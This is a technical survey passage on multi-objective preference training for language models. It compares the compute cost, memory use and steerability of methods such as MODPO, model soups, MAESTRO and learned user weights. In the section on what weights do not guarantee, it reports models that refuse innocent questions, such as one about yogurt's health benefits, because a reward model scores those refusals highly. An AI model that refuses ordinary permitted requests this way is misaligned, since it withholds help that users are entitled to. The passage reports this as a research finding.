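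Few developers would train the whole grid. Zhou and colleagues used ten combinations for three objectives. At the measured rates for question answering, training all ten would take 94 GPU hours with MODPO and 340 with MORLHF. A coarse grid saves money, but some users get a balance that is only close to the one they want.

Storing many models takes much less space if they use LoRA. At 2 bytes per parameter, the 67 million added parameters take about 134 MB per model, so the additions for 66 models come to about 9 GB, less than one copy of the base model. Sixty-six fully fine-tuned models would take about 920 GB.

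A conditioned model needs only one run, but that run may have to be longer because the model must learn to respond to many weights. If a conditioned MORLHF run is twice as long as an ordinary one, the ratio Gupta and colleagues used between conditioned models and soup components, it uses about 28 GPU hours at the safety rate, as many as two ordinary MORLHF runs or seven MODPO runs. A developer who needs more than seven balances would then use fewer GPU hours on one conditioned MORLHF run than on separate MODPO runs. With more objectives, the conditioned run might need to be even longer, but it would have to be about 19 times as long as an ordinary run to use as many GPU hours as 66 MODPO runs.

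### The cost of each response

Fixed-weight models trained with MODPO, MORLHF, RACO or loss weighting take no more compute to run than any other model of the same size. A conditioned model processes just a few extra tokens that state the objective weights.

Decoding-time mixing runs a full model for each objective at every token, so with two objectives it roughly doubles the computing needed to generate text. A service that would otherwise keep eight GPUs busy would need another 192 GPU hours a day. In less than a day and a half, that extra computing would exceed the 264 GPU hours needed to train 66 MODPO models.

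For soups, the amount of computation depends on how often the developer merges the models. A developer who offers a few standard balances merges once for each and then runs ordinary models. Gupta and colleagues warn that merging anew for every request takes a lot of computation as the number of objectives grows. Each merge is fairly quick if the models are already in GPU memory. Merging two 7-billion-parameter models means reading 28 GB and writing 14 GB, about as much data as the GPU reads to generate three tokens for a single user.

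The bigger problem with merging is that each balance of objectives needs its own parameters, while servers save time by processing many requests together with one copy. Thirty-two users who each want a different balance would need 32 merged copies, or 448 GB. Conditioned models avoid this because they take the objective weights as part of the input. Multi-Action-Head DPO also avoids it because all users share the backbone, and only the way the server mixes the output scores differs between them.

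The action heads take up extra memory. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B (a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens), each head is an output layer with about 525 million parameters. Three objectives require two more heads than an ordinary model has, which makes the model about 13% larger. Each extra head takes about 1 GB when the model is in use and about 8 GB in full training. Averaging the heads into one for a single balance of objectives removes this extra memory use.

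Shen and colleagues measured the overhead of a second head on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Model | Average time per response | Memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-head DPO | 9.26 seconds | 14.57 GB | 67.0 |
| Two heads, mixed | 10.46 seconds | 15.61 GB | 66.7 |

The memory increase is about the size of one output layer. The second head probably slows generation by less than the 13% increase in response time suggests, because both models generated tokens at almost the same speed. Multiplying time by speed gives about 620 tokens per response for the single-head model and 698 for the two-head model, so most of the delay seems to come from longer responses.

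Guided decoding, which Shen and colleagues combined with the heads, is far slower. In their timing test, it took 39 seconds when it reused the model's stored calculations from one step to the next, and 165 seconds when it didn't. Random sampling took 10 seconds.

### The cheapest method for each use

The estimates below are for two objectives and assume that a DPO run on about 10,000 pairs takes 4 GPU hours, as a MODPO run does in the safety task.

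For one fixed balance between objectives, DPO loss weighting needs the least compute if the same pairs have labels for both objectives, with a single run taking about 4 GPU hours. MODPO needs about 8, or 4 if a suitable margin reward model already exists. The two methods have different optima, however, and training the margin reward model is worth the extra compute for a developer who wants the best model for the weighted sum of rewards. MORLHF would need about 22 GPU hours for the same goal.

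When a developer wants only a few balances, a DPO soup takes the least compute. Its two training runs take about 8 GPU hours in total, whether the developer makes three merged models from them or ten, and the merged models take no extra compute to use. Multi-Action-Head DPO processes the same pairs in one run, so its training should take a similar amount of compute. MODPO takes about 24 GPU hours for six balances, which is a small expense for most developers, so better trade-offs could easily justify it.

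For a continuous range of trade-offs, an offline conditioned model such as HyperDPO probably needs the least compute overall. Even if its training run takes twice as long as a loss-weighting run, it uses about 8 GPU hours when the labels share the same pairs, and it adds almost no compute to each response. Multi-Action-Head DPO needs about the same compute to train and slightly more to use. MO-ODPO needs more because of its sampling and reward models, but it can combine separate datasets and still requires only one language-model training run.

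## How well each approach can be steered

A conditioned model can replace dozens of separately trained ones only if its behaviour follows the weights a user enters. Researchers usually test this by running the model with a series of different weights and plotting the average scores. A model that responds to the weights in the wrong order can produce the same long, smooth curve as one that follows them, so the curve suggests good control but does not prove it.

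### Measures of steerability

Researchers can check three things from the scores at each weight alone: how much the scores differ between the extreme weights, how evenly they are spaced, and whether they are in the right order, with each score rising whenever its weight does. They mostly judge spacing and order by eye.

Hypervolume reduces a whole front to one number. With two objectives, it is the area of all the score combinations that at least one point on the front matches or beats, measured from a chosen reference point. Take models A and B from the earlier example, with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of 8 and 3 for A and 6 and 7 for B, and add a model E with scores of 2 and 9. If the reference point is zero on both scores, E covers a strip 2 wide and 9 high, B adds a strip 4 wide and 7 high, and A adds one 2 wide and 3 high:

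$$2\times 9 + 4\times 7 + 2\times 3 = 52.$$

Without B, the area is only 36, so hypervolume rewards good compromises as well as extreme scores. The size of that reward depends on the reference point. Moving the point to −10 on both scores raises the total to 322, and B's contribution of 16 falls from 31% of the total to 5%. *Which Preferences to Train On?*, by MAESTRO's developers, sets the reference point slightly below the worst score of any method tested, so adding one poor baseline can change every method's result. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable.

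Hypervolume also does not depend on which weights produced each point. Suppose A, B and E are three settings of one conditioned model, and a user requests helpfulness weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in turn. The table compares a model that responds correctly (A, B, E) with one that responds in reverse (E, B, A) and one that always behaves like B. The last three columns use the weighted score at the requested weights.

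| Response to the weights | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Lowest weighted score | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Reversed | 52 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Always B | 42 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.6 |

The reversed model has a perfect Pareto front but gives users the opposite of what they ask for. The model that ignores the weights has the smallest gap, and MAESTRO acknowledges this problem when using the measure. The average weighted score detects the reversed model, but it also rises with general quality, so a strong model that ignores the weights can score higher than a weaker one that follows them.

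An outside judge can check whether a change in scores reflects a real change in the responses. Gupta and colleagues used Gemini to compare MO-ODPO's responses with another method's at the same weights, but a generally better model could win that comparison without following the weights. A more direct test would have the judge pick the safer of two responses from the same model, one written at a harmlessness weight of 0.2 and the other at 0.8.

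### How an ideal model would respond

Even the optimal model for the weighted reward can fail the checks for order and spacing. With two objectives and $w_2 = 1-w_1$, the formula for the optimal model gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r_1]}{dw_1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\text{Var}(r_1)-\text{Cov}(r_1,r_2)\big),$$

where the variance and covariance are those of the model's responses to a prompt. If the objectives conflict, the covariance is negative and the score rises with its weight. If they go together and the second reward varies more, the score can fall. For example, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.72, the covariance is 1.44 and the variance of $r_1$ is only 1. Moving weight to the first objective then lowers its score, because the second reward had been improving both. A safer check is the difference between the two scores, which changes at a rate of $\text{Var}(r_1-r_2)/\beta$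 and so never falls at the optimum.

How evenly the model's behaviour changes with the weights depends on $\beta$. In the earlier pair with a helpfulness gap of 1 and a harmlessness gap of −2, suppose the reference model writes each response half the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal model writes the more helpful response 1% of the time at a helpfulness weight of 0.5, 12% at 0.6, 73% at 0.7 and 98% at 0.8, so most of the change happens between 0.6 and 0.7. With $\beta=0.5$, the change is more gradual, and the same weights give 27%, 40%, 55% and 69%. Averages over many prompts can hide abrupt changes on individual prompts, because these happen at different weights for different prompts. Das and Dennis showed in 1997 that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced points on a Pareto front.

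### Choosing a model and adjusting a model

Whether a user chooses among fixed models or adjusts one system does not depend on the training loss, because both kinds exist in both families:

| | A training run for each weight vector | Weights adjustable after training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-type loss | MODPO, DPO loss weighting, RACO | MO-ODPO, HyperDPO, DPO soups, Multi-Action-Head DPO |
| Reinforcement learning | MORLHF | Conditioned REINFORCE, MAESTRO, rewarded soups |

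A developer can choose DPO for its simplicity and still get a steerable model, while using reinforcement learning does not guarantee steerability.

With two objectives, a set of fixed models can offer fairly fine control. Suppose a user wants a helpfulness weight of 0.75 and the nearest model has a weight of 0.7. If both models are optimal for their weights, the loss in penalised weighted reward is at most

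$$(w-w')\cdot\big(J(w)-J(w')\big),$$

where $w$ is the requested weight vector, $w'$ the nearest available one, and $J$ the vector of average scores. If the exact model would be 0.5 points more helpful and 0.5 points less harmless, the user loses at most 0.05. The practical difficulty is the number of models that three or more objectives require.

Separate training runs also vary for reasons unrelated to the objective weights, so a model trained with a higher helpfulness weight may turn out less helpful than one trained with a slightly lower weight. Zhou and colleagues' published fronts for MODPO can't show this because they leave out the checkpoints that fell behind the front. A conditioned model has no such variation between settings, but it has to use the same parameters for all of them, which may narrow its range.

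### MO-ODPO against conditioned reinforcement learning

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO and a conditioned REINFORCE model at 11 weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On both tasks, MO-ODPO's points were evenly spaced along its front, and the REINFORCE model was less steerable. They give no numerical score for steerability, so this judgement is based on the plots. Both models were trained on weights rounded to one decimal place, so the 11 weightings were the same ones used in training, and the test doesn't show how well either model can be steered at weights in between, such as 0.37.

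A model that responds more strongly to the weights is not always better, as one example shows. A user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. At a harmlessness weight of 0.8, both models decline. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the REINFORCE model suggests a fake résumé and invented skills, while MO-ODPO advises against the plan and lists the risks. The REINFORCE model changes its behaviour more, but most developers would prefer MO-ODPO's answer at both settings.

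The MAESTRO paper reports a failed attempt to reproduce MO-ODPO's steerability. MO-ODPO was trained on LLaMA-2-7B with LoRA, after trials of several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and Dirichlet parameters. Its scores stayed bunched together for all four epochs, whereas MAESTRO, which uses PPO, produced a wide front from the same base model. The paper attributes the failure to its own set-up, because the original experiments used a larger model, longer training and full fine-tuning. It also suggests that the base model must already give clearly different responses on both objectives.

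On BeaverTails, the two reward models ranked only 26% of response pairs in the same order, so changing the weights should have reversed many labels. Too little conflict between the objectives therefore probably doesn't explain the result. The wording of the prompt may explain part of it. MAESTRO's prompt describes each objective and tells the model to follow the weights, while MO-ODPO's lists only the objectives' names and weights. Removing the descriptions from MAESTRO's prompt reduced MAESTRO's range at the extremes.

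The two comparisons had opposite results, and in each the method's own developers ran the test. These results do not show that either the DPO loss or reinforcement learning makes conditioned models easier to steer.

### How the training weights cause collapse

The distribution of training weights has a clearer effect. Gupta and colleagues varied the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$, which sets this distribution in MO-ODPO. On Anthropic-HH, a low $\alpha$ made the model collapse into two modes, so it could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On TL;DR summaries, a high $\alpha$ made responses collapse around a single point, whatever weights the user entered. The best values were 1.0 for Anthropic-HH and 0.7 for TL;DR.

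With two objectives, the first weight falls between 0.25 and 0.75 a third of the time when $\alpha=0.5$, half the time when $\alpha=1$, and about 90% of the time when $\alpha=5$. The model therefore trains on few balanced weightings when $\alpha$ is low and few extreme ones when it is high.

MAESTRO's developers also found no single best distribution with PPO, so the problem is not specific to DPO. On Anthropic-HH, $\alpha=5$ worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but collapsed the front for humour and helpfulness, which $\alpha=0.5$ restored. This may depend on how strongly the objectives conflict. Their reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed on 26% of response pairs, those for humour and helpfulness on 38%, and those for summary quality and faithfulness on 44%. When the conflict is strong, the extremes are easy to learn because a model can simply refuse or comply, so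 it needs more training on intermediate weights. When the conflict is weaker, only extreme weights may change the labels or rewards enough for the model to learn a difference. Three pairs of objectives are too few to confirm this, and Gupta and colleagues used different reward models for summaries.

### Panacea, Conditional Language Policy and MAESTRO

Some conditioned models apply the weights to their parameters instead of putting them in the prompt. Panacea (Zhong et al., 2024) uses the user's weights to scale separate learned directions, one for each objective, in every LoRA layer. Conditional Language Policy (CLP; Wang et al., 2024) keeps several versions of some or all of the parameters and combines them according to the weights. It trains these combinations directly on sampled weights, unlike an ordinary soup.

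The table compares MAESTRO's results on BeaverTails with those of Panacea and three other methods, averaged over five seeds. Bone Soups is a variant of rewarded soups that trains each component model on an uneven mixture of the rewards, here weighted 0.7 and 0.3, instead of on a single reward.

| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Lowest weighted score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.16 |
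| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.00 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.03 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.16 |

Panacea has a small gap but the lowest average, so it performs about equally across preference weights but not especially well at any of them. Adding the gap to the lowest score gives each method's highest score, which is 2.4 for Bone Soups, 2.3 for rewarded soups and 1.9 for MAESTRO. Bone Soups and rewarded soups are therefore better than MAESTRO for some users and much worse for others.

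On summaries, Panacea ranked last of the five methods by hypervolume (0.79) but first by average weighted score (0.67). Its scores ranged from −0.62 to 2.52 depending on the weights.

MAESTRO reimplemented Panacea to get these scores because no version of the original code would run in its set-up. It also re-scored the harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO's own method stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind, which suggests that much of Rewards-in-Context's control was specific to the original scoring models.

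There is less evidence for CLP, which neither Gupta and colleagues nor MAESTRO's developers tested. Gupta and colleagues do mention that CLP's developers found that combining weights in the parameters with weights in the prompt can improve steerability. CLP's developers also found that models given the weights only in the prompt are particularly sensitive to the choice of training weights, which is consistent with the collapses described above.

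Another experiment with MAESTRO tested whether a model learns to follow weights in general. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness was prompted for humour and helpfulness, and vice versa. The models covered most of the new fronts, with four to five times the range of the untrained base model given the same prompts. However, both pairs include helpfulness, so only one objective was new each time.

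A model's outputs may also change little with the weights because the objectives leave little to trade off. When a different reward replaced the summary-quality reward, MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries at every weight. Results from MORLHF, which trains a separate model for each weight vector, varied only slightly. Evaluators can therefore train a few separate models at different weights to see how much range is attainable before attributing a narrow range to a conditioned model.

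### Sweeping the head weights

Shen and colleagues varied the weights on the output layers of Multi-Action-Head DPO and conclude that the weights give smooth control with little interference. In mathematics, engagement rose steadily with its weight while accuracy fell only modestly. But the single heads' engagement scores, given earlier, differ by only about a twentieth of the improvement from training, so the user controls very little of it. In tutoring, the scores did not even follow the order of the weights:

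| Setting | Tutoring accuracy | Tutoring engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy head only | 0.701 | 0.445 |
| Equal mixture | 0.689 | 0.451 |
| Engagement head only | 0.695 | 0.448 |

The equal mixture had the lowest accuracy and the highest engagement of the three settings. These differences are small enough to be noise, and if they are, the steering effect is too weak to measure reliably.

Guided decoding had a much larger effect. Without the trained heads, switching the guide from accuracy to engagement raised engagement in mathematics by 0.26 and lowered accuracy by 0.10. This switch offered only two settings rather than continuous control. Guided decoding could still be more useful than the head weights to a developer who needs users to notice a difference, if slower generation is acceptable.

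### What a weight does not guarantee

Gupta and colleagues caution that weights in a prompt can guide a model's responses but cannot guarantee that each one reflects the requested balance. The model learns only a tendency, because training is based on average rewards. A rule against giving out certain information should therefore be separate from the weights and apply at every setting.

The weights also steer a model towards whatever the reward models score highly. In the MAESTRO experiments on Anthropic-HH, models with a high harmlessness weight refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, while an independent one penalised them. Judged only by the training rewards, the refusals would look like successful steering.

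Equal weights may not give objectives equal influence either. In the earlier example of two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the second has five times the influence at equal weights. Their influence is equal only when the first has a weight of 5/6, or about 0.83, so a user who moves the slider for the first reward's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 may see little change. MO-ODPO reduces this problem by rescaling each reward to run roughly from 0 to 1, but one objective's scores can still cluster near 0.5 while the other's cover the whole range.

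A developer can correct the slider after training by measuring the scores at many weights and relabelling the settings so that equal steps produce similar changes in the scores. This works only if the scores keep moving in the expected direction as the weight increases, and the developer has to repeat it when the typical prompts change.

### Inferring the weights from the prompt

Many users would not know what weights to choose even if they worked perfectly. Liu, Xu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants advice on a sensitive political topic and has to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. Preference Orchestrator (PRO), their method described earlier, predicts the weights from the prompt instead. Its training targets come from the reward models' scores for each preferred response $y^+$:

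$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big(r_k(x,y^+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(r_j(x,y^+)/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much of the weight goes to the objective with the highest score. With $\tau=1$, scores of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for truthfulness give weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

PRO clearly improved on equal weights in the benchmarks described earlier, but its targets are hard to justify as measures of importance. Nearly every answer to a harmless question scores highly on harmlessness, so PRO can give harmlessness a large weight even when it makes no difference to the choice between answers. The targets also depend on each reward's arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to every truthfulness score would not change any predicted preference, but it would make the weights in the example equal.

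Liu, Xu and colleagues also present a theorem that PRO comes closer to the best achievable result than fixed weights do. Their formula for PRO gives a lower bound on its shortfall. This bound shrinks as the training data grows, but the shortfall itself may not. The argument also depends on the calculated targets being the correct weights. For both reasons, the benchmark results are better evidence than the theorem.

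PRO also helps to train models that accept weights from the user. When PRO replaced random weights in a method similar to Rewards-in-Context, the summary-quality score rose from 1.35 to 1.46 and the faithfulness score from −0.21 to −0.19. This test compares ways of choosing training weights, since every method was scored at equal weights.

PRO's main limitation for an individual user is that it predicts one set of weights per prompt. Two people who ask the same question get the same weights, even if one wants a cautious answer and the other a blunt one.

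### Learning an individual user's weights

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, instead learn the weights from a user's choices between responses. They first train a set of specialised models with a DPO-type loss. Each one has an implicit reward $h_k$, and the system assumes that the user's choices follow a weighted sum of these rewards:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big[h_k(y_1)-h_k(y_2)\big]\Big).$$

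Only the weights $\lambda_k$ are unknown, so fitting them is an ordinary logistic regression. Suppose one specialised model covers helpfulness and another covers harmlessness. A user chooses the first response 27% of the time when it is 1 point more helpful and 2 points more harmful, and 88% of the time when it is 1 point better on both. The weighted sums of the score differences must then be −1 and 2, and the only solution is a weight of 1 on each objective. Many different weights would fit either kind of pair alone, so the user has to compare pairs with different combinations of score differences.

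The system then mixes the models' logits using the learned weights. The weights need not sum to one, because the reference model makes up the difference. A second version samples from the reference model and accepts or rejects the results. It performed about as well, but it becomes inefficient when the user's ideal model is far from the reference.

Chow and colleagues tested the method with Gemma 3 models of up to 4 billion parameters. They compared it with RLHF trained separately for each user, which served as a practical upper limit.

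| Task | Specialised models | Share of per-user RLHF performance | Approximate number below which performance fell sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions from UltraFeedback | 30 | 83% | 7 |
| Writing prompts for an image generator | 32 | 88% | 5 |
| Sleep coaching | 15 | 72% | 13 |

The method also beat soups that averaged the models' parameters, even with tuned soup weights. It needed about seven specialised models on UltraFeedback, although that dataset has only four labelled qualities. One model per named objective may therefore be too few to describe what an individual wants.

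The theory behind the method assumes that every reward is a linear function of features already present in the reference model. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that, even under this assumption, the bound on the shortfall does not reach zero when the specialised models can represent the user's ideal model perfectly. The tests used five users per task, simulated by reward models, utility functions or an AI rater. Real people would be less consistent and might not make enough comparisons to determine 15 or 30 weights.
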